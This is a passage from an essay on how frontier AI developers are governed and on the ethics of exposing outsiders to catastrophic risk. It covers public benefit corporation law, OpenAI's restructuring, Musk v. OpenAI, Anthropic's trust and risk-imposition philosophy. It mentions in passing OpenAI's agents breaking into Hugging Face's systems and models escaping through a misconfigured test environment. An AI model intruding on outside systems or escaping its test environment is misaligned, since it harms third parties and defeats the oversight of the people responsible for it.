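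Stockholders who do reach court will find it hard to win. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself create a conflict of interest, so a director whose shares are worth billions can count as disinterested when deciding whether to delay a profitable model. If a director without a conflict fails to strike the balance, that isn't disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says it is, which usually spares the director from paying damages.

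The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and needn't publish the report unless the company's own rules require it. The law doesn't require an independent audit, as CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* points out.

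Courts have had few chances to interpret these rules. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a case about the sale of control of MPower Financing. MPower is a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, and it was short of cash. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as Revlon. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) describes the decision as the first on whether Revlon covers public benefit corporations. The judge held that it does not. According to Reed Smith's *Decision of first impression*, he suggested that courts might examine such sales more strictly than other decisions, but he dismissed every claim under the statute's protection for directors without defining the stricter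 test.

This protection helps a board that wants to turn down money for the sake of its mission, but it would also cover a board whose stockholders complained that it had given the mission too little weight.

### OpenAI's move from charity to company

OpenAI was wholly a nonprofit until 2019, when it set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary to raise money from investors. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, which was 100 times for the earliest investors. Anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and its directors had no duty to make profits for investors.

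In November 2023 those directors dismissed Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, other investors and staff with valuable equity pressed for his return. He returned five days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but in practice they needed the cooperation of people who stood to lose a lot of money.

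The following year OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's oversight of it. Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and Bonta conducted his own. More than 30 people, including Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees, asked the two officials to stop the plan. OpenAI then agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Dorff and Whitmer, two of the signatories, replied in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (2025) that the power to appoint directors was not enough, because Delaware law would let those directors choose profit over purpose. They wanted the company's charter to put the mission first and someone independent to be able to enforce it.

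OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalisation, in October 2025. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. In exchange for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained several commitments:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders.
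- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it.
- The company reports publicly on its mission every year. The nonprofit gives California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of mission or control.

The commitment on safety goes well beyond the ordinary statute and gives Dorff and Whitmer part of what they asked for. Directors may still balance the mission against profit in other matters, so someone has to decide which matters count as safety issues. A larger gap is that directors may still take a risk for the sake of the mission, though not for money. A director who sincerely believes that a less careful rival is about to take the lead can comply with the clause and still vote to release a dangerous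 model, using the mission argument that humanity will be better off.

The nonprofit's independence is also in some doubt. The Delaware terms require only two of its directors, one of them the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, so the same people can fill most of the seats on both. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

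If OpenAI breaks its agreement with California, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office can take the matter to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into, can't enforce them.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a donor who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its mission himself. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, alleging that they had broken a charitable trust, meaning a binding commitment to use gifts for a charitable purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that he asked the court to order more than $130 billion paid to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the restructuring.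 OpenAI's lawyers answered that its mission had not changed, the nonprofit was still in charge, and Musk's gifts had come with no commitment to remain a nonprofit.

The court never decided who was right about the mission. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, and the jury found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), published in July, mentions no ruling on such an appeal. It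 describes an appeal under way in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, and CBS News quotes testimony that it had created around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. That gain doesn't settle whether the charity is serving its purpose, which is that AI should benefit humanity, because a richer nonprofit might still oversee a more dangerous company.

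Even a victory for Musk would have helped outsiders only indirectly, because he was suing over control and money, not the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk owns a rival company. Few people without a commercial interest could afford a three-week trial against a company of that size.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general represents humanity in its affairs as Jennings does in OpenAI's. The company has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Willison (2026) found in the Delaware records that its first charter gave its purpose as developing AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity".

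In both versions, the purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI". Unlike the mission Anthropic describes to the public, the purpose in its charter includes building the technology. A board that decided to stop building AI permanently would probably have to explain how it was still pursuing that purpose, or ask stockholders to change it. Delaying a model is much easier to defend, because the charter says to develop AI "responsibly".

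Anthropic saw early on that the legal form would not be enough. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company concedes that this form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". It therefore created a trust with places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust's special Class T share lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would have to choose directors willing to dismiss him.

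Anthropic's trust exists to serve a purpose and has no named beneficiaries who could take the trustees to court. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust agreement could be enforced by the company or by groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. If the trustees neglected safety, the people put at risk would depend on the company or those stockholders to act.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the drafts of its prospectus show its founders gaining power alongside the trust. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts and finds that the first left control with the trust. A later draft added a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven founders run. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one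 vote on how to use the share, and if they can't agree, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the other stockholders' votes. The arrangement has no fixed end date, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), it lapses about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company.

The trust chooses most of the board, while the founders control most other votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees concluded that the founders were no longer committed to safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. If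 he is right, the trust stops being an outside check on the founders when they and their staff agree that the trustees are wrong.

According to the prospectus, once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. If the trust's share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors must still follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But Anthropic tells investors it can't assure them that it will achieve what it calls its Company Purpose, and only stockholders would be able to sue over the balance.

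OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule than Anthropic's when safety is at stake. They must ignore the stockholders' financial interests, while Anthropic's directors have the ordinary duty to balance those interests against the public benefit and the interests of the people affected.

### Do these structures put safety before profit?

Defenders of these arrangements can say that outsiders need a right to sue less than they need directors who are free to protect them. A board that investors can't easily punish can at least choose caution. If everyone could sue, courts would have to decide who spoke for humanity, because people want different things from AI.

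This freedom matters most when someone offers to buy the company. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused, and *Drakes Landing* supports that view. Anthropic has also warned investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, so they would have little basis for saying they were surprised if it does.

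The clearest case of a developer holding back a product is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to scrap the release of its latest model amid security concerns, which CNA reports alongside the mission-only rule. This was a real commercial sacrifice, but CNA's account does not show that the rule or the safety committee caused it. The directors of a conventional company may also cancel a product that fails its tests, and they often have good financial reasons to, since an unsafe product can drive away customers and attract lawsuits.

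A better test would be a model safe enough to sell but, in the directors' view, too dangerous for the world. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told La Nación that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". It could be very costly for Anthropic, whose commitments for chips and data centres the Los Angeles Times puts at roughly $500 billion. The company must pay much of that whether or not it uses them. Its directors may lawfully stop selling a dangerous model, but those payments would still be due while they waited for a safer one.

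## When does exposing someone to a risk wrong them?

An outsider who can't sue a developer may still have a moral complaint against it. Hugging Face can complain of an actual break-in, but most people can complain only that a developer has raised their chance of being harmed. Philosophers disagree about when raising someone's risk wrongs them.

An absolute right against every risk would forbid driving, flying and cooking, because each slightly raises someone else's chance of dying. But if people had no right against risk at all, a man who played Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger would violate none of her rights as long as the chamber was empty. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to keep such a right without banning ordinary activities. The right could cover only risks above some threshold, or it could cover all risks but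 not be absolute.

### Roulette and toast

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, compares the roulette player with a man making toast. The toaster might start a fire that kills his neighbour, but the chance is one in billions, and the neighbour has no right that he go without toast. A threshold of risk does not seem to explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000, and the roulette player picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The sleeper's chance of dying is then 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but he is still playing roulette with her life.

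Thresholds also give the wrong answer when a risk falls on many people. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) imagines a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a 1 in a million chance. With a threshold between those two figures, only using the pond would violate anyone's rights, although using the river is far more likely to kill somebody (about 63%, if the risks are independent). A frontier developer's risks are like those from the river, because they reach almost everyone.

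McCarthy therefore prefers the second option. On his view, every imposed risk infringes a right, but good enough reasons can make the infringement permissible. For example, if your neighbour will die without a small dose of a drug you own while you are away on holiday, she may take it, though she then owes you for it. McCarthy measures the burden a risk places on the person exposed by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 1 in 10 chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a 1 in 100 chance of a hundred-unit harm. The greater the burden, the more good it takes to justify it. The pleasure of a Sunday drive is enough to justify a one in a million chance of killing someone who lives by the road. Speeding needs a stronger reason, such as a dying passenger, and in normal circumstances nothing would justify exposing a person to high levels of radiation without her consent.

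But someone might enjoy playing roulette on the man by the road, using a gun with a million chambers, exactly as much as the driver enjoys the Sunday drive. The burden and the benefit are the same, yet most people would still forbid the game. McCarthy suggests that this is because the player intends to impose the risk, while the driver merely foresees it. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken. A third party offers him a slice of toast if he will play low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He wants only the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but he behaves hardly any better than the man who enjoys the game.

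Smith proposes separating how probable a harm is from how normal it is. Roughly, a harm is normal if it wouldn't call for a special explanation. If a toaster fire kills the man next door, investigators will look for one, such as faulty wiring or a broken alarm. If a gun goes off during Russian roulette, no further explanation is needed, even if there were so many empty revolvers on the table that the shot was very unlikely.

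Much of the disagreement over AI seems to be about whether a catastrophe would need a special explanation. Sceptics think that human extinction would take a long chain of strange failures, as a fatal toaster fire does. But Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If a developer built a superintelligence without one and lost control of it, few people would need a special explanation for the result, just as they wouldn't for a death in Russian roulette. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about which kind of risk the developer is taking.

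### Forbidding a risk or paying for it

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. He considered drawing the line at some amount of expected harm. But people who believe in natural rights usually think that stealing even a pin violates them, so they can't dismiss a harm as too small to count, and he saw no principled place for them to draw the line. He then asked what others may do about a risky act, and described three policies:

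1. Forbid it and punish whoever does it, even if no harm results.
2. Allow it if whoever does it compensates the people actually harmed.
3. Allow it if whoever does it compensates everyone exposed, harmed or not.

We apply the second policy to many accidents, but Nozick argues that it can't cover everything, because people fear some harms even when they know they will be fully compensated. You might envy a man who slipped outside a house, broke his arm and collected $2,000. But if someone told you that he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month afraid. People whose arms he didn't break would get nothing for their fear. Developers who warn of extinction and keep building also frighten people whom they never compensate.

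Nozick thought the third policy was the fairest, but working out and paying for every small risk would be enormously expensive. The legal philosopher Charles Fried offered a cheaper alternative. He suggested that people would agree to a common pool of normal risks, in which I may endanger you a little by driving and you may endanger me in exchange. Nozick objected that a child who is run over never gets to impose such risks in return. Most adults are in the child's position with frontier AI, since they bear the risk and will never be able to impose a similar one.

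Death raises a further problem for compensation, because the victim isn't there to receive it. Nozick suggests that people could, while still alive, sell their right to this compensation to a company that buys many such rights. This would work tolerably well for road deaths, but after an extinction there would be no company to collect and no developer to pay. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, proposes that it is wrong to risk more damage than anyone could realistically repair. Extinction exceeds that limit, though a break-in to a company's servers probably doesn't.

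Banning a risky activity can also harm the people who are banned from it. Steigleder (2012, *Risk and Rights*) argues that an ethics of risk must respect the rights of those who impose risks as well as those who bear them. Nozick gives the example of a man with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive, although he might have driven all his life without hurting anyone. The ban takes away something that almost everyone else has, so the people it makes safer should help to pay for his taxis. But neighbours who stop a manufacturer from using an efficient and very dangerous process owe him no compensation, because he can still earn his living in other ways. A developer that had to give up its most dangerous models would be much more like the manufacturer than the man with epilepsy.

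Small risks can also add up to a large one. Nozick saw no fair way for people without a common authority to decide which of many slightly dangerous activities should continue. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, sees the same danger in AI. If a developer accepts a 2% chance of extinction for one model, it will presumably accept the same chance for the next, and rivals can claim they may do so too. If each release carries a 2% risk, extinction becomes more likely than survival by the 35th release.

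### Does the wrong lie in the harm or in the risk?

In her essay "Imposing Risks", Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that she turns on her stove and, through a freak accident, kills her neighbour. She thinks she was allowed to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death, although critics deny that both can be true. In a similar case from her later book, *The Realm of Rights*, a man flips the light switch in his hall every evening. One night, through a series of coincidences nobody could have predicted, this causes a flash of electricity that burns the woman next door. Thomson (1990) argues that he infringed the woman's claim not to be harmed, though he was not at fault. If we had known about the electrical fault, we would have told him not to touch the switch, and it would be odd to think the act became wrong only because we told him.

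Thomson is talking about claims against harm, and elsewhere she argues against a separate right not to be exposed to risk. Her approach gives a developer little guidance before a release, because whether it infringes anyone's claim depends on what the model goes on to do. It also seems too lenient toward people who take risks that happen to cause no harm. McCarthy instead assumes that whether an act is permissible depends on the consequences one should expect, while granting that much can be said for the other view. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek judges risks by the evidence. According to a review of his book in the law journal Jotwell, he thinks people must take reasonable care to look for that evidence before they act. So a developer that never tested a model for dangerous abilities could not excuse itself by saying it had seen no sign of them.

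In an earlier article, *The moral significance of risking*, Oberdiek also tries to explain how a risk can matter morally when no harm follows. He argues that it affects a person's autonomy. Suppose somebody hides traps in the field behind your house, and you walk across without stepping on one. You are unhurt and suspect nothing, but he has taken away some of your safe routes, and part of running your own life is having enough safe options to choose from. A review in Jotwell objects that Oberdiek does not show how a risk reduces autonomy. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth plausibly wrongs Adam, but it is hard to say what he has lost, since he went where he meant to go. If imposing a risk does narrow people's options, a risk of extinction narrows them more than any other,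 because they can't avoid it by going somewhere else.

Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, asks what separates Thomson's man at the light switch from a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. Neither is to blame, and both would be surprised to learn what was about to happen. Burri answers that driving is permissible only if the driver observes duties of care, such as getting proper training and slowing down in bad weather, whereas using a light switch requires no such precautions. By this test, training frontier models imposes risk. Altman's demand for a strong case that a model will stay under human control amounts to a duty of care.

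Some philosophers hold that the careful driver should bear the harm if either she or the pedestrian must, because she chose to drive and he made no comparable choice. Burri replies that the choice alone is not enough to decide this. It also matters whether the driver knew what burdens came with driving, and whether she chose under real equality of opportunity. If one rule has to hold in just and unjust societies alike, Burri thinks it should depend on culpability. She is discussing emergencies in which someone must act at once to save a life, so her argument does not apply neatly to a company that the law still has time to restrain. But it shows why care matters so much. A developer that met every duty of care and still caused damage would resemble the careful driver, whereas one whose models escaped through a misconfigured test environment has a weaker excuse.

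### A fair exchange of risks

Adding up everyone's benefits and harms leaves out who bears the risk and who gains from it. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that a utilitarian sees no moral difference between exposing yourself to a serious danger for some advantage and exposing someone else to it for the same advantage.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tries to keep that difference without forbidding ordinary activities. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can override. He considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. You let me drive past your house, I let you drive past mine, and we both get to travel. The two sides need not exchange the same kind of risk. A woman who lives near a chemical works may gain nothing from it, but she may gain from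 the medicines, railways and power stations that endanger other people a little.

Hansson's criterion explains why a large total benefit may not be enough to justify a risk. If a city saves money by burying its waste beside one village, the villagers can object even if the city gains far more than they lose. But Hansson leaves open what "advantage" should be compared with. Nearly everyone is better off with modern industry than with no industry, so almost any industrial risk would pass on that comparison, though few would pass if compared with the best system anyone could design. Similarly, AI may well leave a person better off than she would be with no AI, but worse off than if the companies built it more slowly.

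### Complaints before and after

Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. T. M. Scanlon, its best-known defender, compares people's complaints one at a time. In his example, an accident traps a technician, Jones, in a television transmitter room, where he will suffer painful electric shocks for an hour unless someone interrupts the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his and the viewers can't add theirs together.

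It is less clear what a person's complaint is when all she faces is a risk. Some contractualists judge her complaint ex ante, by her prospects, and others ex post, by what happens to her. In an example from Johann Frick, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, and each would have a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so an ex post contractualist should choose the first. But before anyone knows who will die, the second vaccine offers every child a better prospect. Most parents would want it, and Frick also favours it.

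Like an absolute right against risk, the ex post view seems to forbid ordinary activities. Air travel will eventually kill someone on the ground, and no passenger's convenience compares with that person's life. Scanlon (1998) answered that the likelihood of harm affects how much care we owe but does not weaken the victim's complaint. He later moved towards the ex ante view. Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, argues that the ex post view is still tenable, but accepts that it seems to forbid many valuable activities and that its defenders must answer this objection.

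Judging ex ante can be too permissive. Suppose doctors could cure a million children by performing a fatal experiment on 1,000 of them, chosen by lot. Each child would again have a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health. Frick rejects this scheme because, once the lots are drawn, the doctors must kill particular children who have an overwhelming complaint. The vaccine involves no such stage. Frontier development seems to pass Frick's test too, since nobody has to pick out the people a runaway model would kill.

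Other contractualists put more weight on how the person imposing the risk behaves. James Lenman thinks that someone who has a worthwhile purpose and takes reasonable precautions can justify herself even to an unlucky victim. Rahul Kumar argues that unjustified risk-taking wrongs you even if you escape unhurt, because the risk-taker has disregarded a protection you were entitled to expect. Endörfer notes that Kumar, unusually for a contractualist, also treats compensation as important. Endörfer sees a duty to compensate as a compromise between banning and simply allowing very beneficial activities that are bound to harm someone.

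### One chance in a thousand, for everyone

Suppose a new technology gives each of eight billion people a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. It matters a great deal whether the deaths would be independent or everyone would die together.

| | Independent risks | Fully correlated risks |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths | 8 million | 8 million |
| Most likely result | About 8 million people die | Nobody dies |
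| Chance that everyone dies | Practically nil | 1 in 1,000 |

In the independent case, the number of deaths would almost certainly fall within 10,000 of eight million. Road traffic and air pollution are roughly like this, because they kill a fairly predictable number of people every year. The correlated case is closer to what people fear from a superintelligent AI that no one can control.

If we follow McCarthy and measure each person's burden by multiplying harm and probability, both cases involve eight billion equally serious infringements. An ex ante contractualist would also treat the cases as equivalent, because each person has the same chance of survival in both. Hansson's criterion doesn't clearly distinguish them either. If anything, extinction looks perfectly fair by that criterion, because it kills everyone.

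An ex post contractualist may even prefer the correlated case. In the independent case, millions of people are virtually certain to have the strongest complaint anyone can have. In the correlated case, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody will have one. Someone who follows Thomson and looks for actual infringements of claims against harm would also expect millions in the independent case and most probably none in the correlated case. So the theories that give the most weight to actual victims can provide the weakest grounds for objecting to a gamble with extinction. An ex post contractualist can avoid this by not discounting complaints for the low probability that anyone will die, but then she has to forbid air travel as well.

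The cases do differ in whether victims could be compensated. Suppose the developer owed $1 million for each death. The independent case would cost it $8 trillion, or $1,000 for each person alive, and the survivors could at least try to make it pay. In the correlated case, it would most probably owe nothing because nobody had died, and if everyone died, there would be nobody left to compensate.

Most of these theories overlook that, besides killing everyone alive at the time, extinction would prevent all later lives and leave nobody to repair the damage or learn from it. Contractualists find the loss of those later lives hard to count, because people who will never exist have no complaints.

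A contractualist could reply that living people care about what outlasts them. Suppose a mother and her three children each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. The chance that all four die is one in a trillion if the risks are independent and 1 in 1,000 if they are perfectly correlated, which gives her a much stronger complaint about the correlated case. But she also has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of outliving at least one of her children if the risks are independent, and no chance if they are correlated, so some parents might prefer the correlated case. Individual complaints can reflect part of the badness of extinction, but they depend too much on what each person happens to fear.

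Including future people in a theory of rights raises another problem. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), in *The paralysis argument*, point out that many everyday acts have large and unforeseeable long-run effects. They argue that, given these effects, the usual moral constraints on doing harm have the absurd implication that we should try to do as little as possible. So anyone who counts extinction as a special kind of loss has to explain why concern for future people should stop a developer from building AI but not stop a motorist from driving.

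### Jonas on gambling with humanity

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas grants that nobody can act without gambling with something that belongs to other people. He thinks a statesman may even risk everything his people have to save them from the worst evil, but never to win them the greatest good, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Nobody, however, may stake the existence of humanity for any purpose. Jonas holds that humanity has a duty to go on existing, so even the consent of everyone now alive would not permit the bet.

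This rule would have stopped the first test of an atomic bomb. As Häggström recounts, some of the physicists who built the bomb had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the risk and concluded that this was very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was highly desirable. The test went ahead in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so the bomb's builders could no longer say they were racing Germany to build one.

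Jonas's rule forbids a developer to accept even a small chance of human extinction in exchange for cures and prosperity. The rule is harder to apply to a developer that says it is trying to prevent something worse, because abstaining may also put humanity at risk. Häggström reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's argument that humanity faces many other threats of extinction, and that AI might save us from them. If both building and abstaining risk humanity's existence, Jonas's rule forbids both and leaves the developer no permissible option.

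His defenders can answer that humans have survived asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers for some 300,000 years, so the chance of one destroying us this century is probably small. But that record is weak evidence about engineered diseases, nuclear war or a rival's AI, which are the dangers a developer is likely to cite.

One could weaken the rule so that it only forbids raising humanity's total chance of extinction. A careful developer that cut the total from 12% to 10%, in the invented figures used earlier, would then be allowed to proceed, but the rule would be a comparison of probabilities, and little of Jonas's ban would remain. One could instead keep the ban for those who create a new danger, while allowing people to leave an old one in place. That would forbid the developer to add the 3% that comes from its own models, even if everyone were safer overall. Neither version is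 fully satisfying, since the first lets anyone gamble with humanity's survival if they can point to someone more dangerous, and the second can require people to do nothing while the danger grows.

### What the theories ask of a developer

These philosophers disagree about why imposing a risk can be wrong, but most of them allow it only under some of the same conditions: the people exposed benefit, the arrangement is reciprocal, whoever imposes the risk takes proper precautions, and there is no less risky way to get the same good. Consent might make up for some unmet conditions, but nobody has asked most outsiders for it.

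If the sceptics are right and the danger is tiny, advanced AI has a fair chance of meeting the first condition, because ordinary usefulness would be enough, as it is for cars. If the danger is nearer to Hubinger's 10%, the benefits would have to be extraordinary and reach the people exposed. A developer that lowered the total risk would benefit every outsider, including those who never use its products. But that benefit depends on what its rivals would otherwise have done, which outsiders can't easily check.

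Frontier development does worst on reciprocity. A cyclist endangered by drivers can buy a car, but a nurse in Manila can't train a frontier model, and no one would let her expose OpenAI's staff to a comparable danger. The staff would also die in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be careful but doesn't make the risk reciprocal. A drunk driver doesn't make a fair exchange with pedestrians by putting his own family in the car. Developers do bear risks from other people's factories and aeroplanes, but hardly any of those could kill everybody.

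Developers do take precautions, although some of the tests meant to find dangers have put outsiders at risk. Drivers know roughly what safe driving requires, but no one yet knows what controlling a superintelligence would require. A developer could therefore follow the best practice in its industry and still not be taking enough care.

It would be wrong for the man to dump the chemical in the river largely because he could have paid for safe disposal. Developers also have slower and more expensive options, such as testing each model for longer or building narrower systems for particular purposes like finding drugs. Any one developer can reply that slowing down alone might leave the lead to someone worse. But the leading developers can't use that excuse as a group, because if they all slowed down, none of them would lose the lead to another.

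## Can expected benefits justify a chance of catastrophe?

Even if all the leading developers slowed down together, some people would die waiting for cures. A developer can therefore argue that AI's probable benefits are worth some chance of disaster. This argument would be just as strong for a developer with no rivals.

The argument for accepting a chance of catastrophe usually relies on expected value, which you get by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If an operation has a 90% chance of giving a patient 20 extra years and a 10% chance of taking away the 2 years she has left, her expected gain is 17.8 years.

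### What people lose without AI

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. He thinks a superintelligence could speed up medical research enough to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

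AI could also make people richer. An economy doubles in 35 years if it grows by 2% a year, and in seven if it grows by 10%. Faster growth could bring a poor family clean water and a decent school decades sooner. AI might also help to prevent wars and stop engineered diseases, so even someone who cared only about humanity's survival might accept some risk to build it.

Most of the people who would gain are outsiders, so slowing down also affects them without their agreement.

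### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. He uses hypothetical risk figures to show what the answer depends on.

In his first model, the only decision is how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year it runs, everyone's consumption grows at a rate g, say 10%, and there is a chance δ, say 1%, that it kills everybody. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

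To compare the gain with the danger, Jones needs to know what a year of life is worth. He puts it at about $250,000 for an American, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that an American consumes in a year. He calls the ratio of these two amounts v(c) and defines it as u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year at consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption.

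Running the AI for another year means a 1% chance of losing all later years, each worth six times what people consume in it. That is a cost of 6% of consumption, and the gain is 10%, so it's worth continuing. In general, it is worth continuing while δ × v(c) is less than g, and people should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

which is 10 in this example. If the risk were 2% a year, the cost would be 12% and they should never start.

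As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars, so v(c) rises from 6 towards 10. How quickly it rises depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing can never rise above a certain ceiling. With γ at 3, each doubling adds only a quarter as much as the last. For a risk of 1% a year, Jones gets these results:

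| γ | Best number of years to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Whether people should accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction or a 1 in 50 chance depends on a fairly technical assumption about the value of money.

In Jones's second model, AI poses a single risk of extinction, at the moment people start using it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in each case.

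| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 and a year of life today has a value of 6, a year of infinite wealth has a value of only 7. If the economy would otherwise stand still, a 1 in 7 chance of extinction would cancel out that gain. Ordinary growth would bring half of the gain anyway, so a 1 in 14 chance, or 7.1%, would be enough to cancel out the rest.

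Longer lives raise the limits much more, because wealth can improve each year of life only so much, and that ceiling doesn't apply to adding years. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and a person who might gain another 100 years has good reason to accept some danger.

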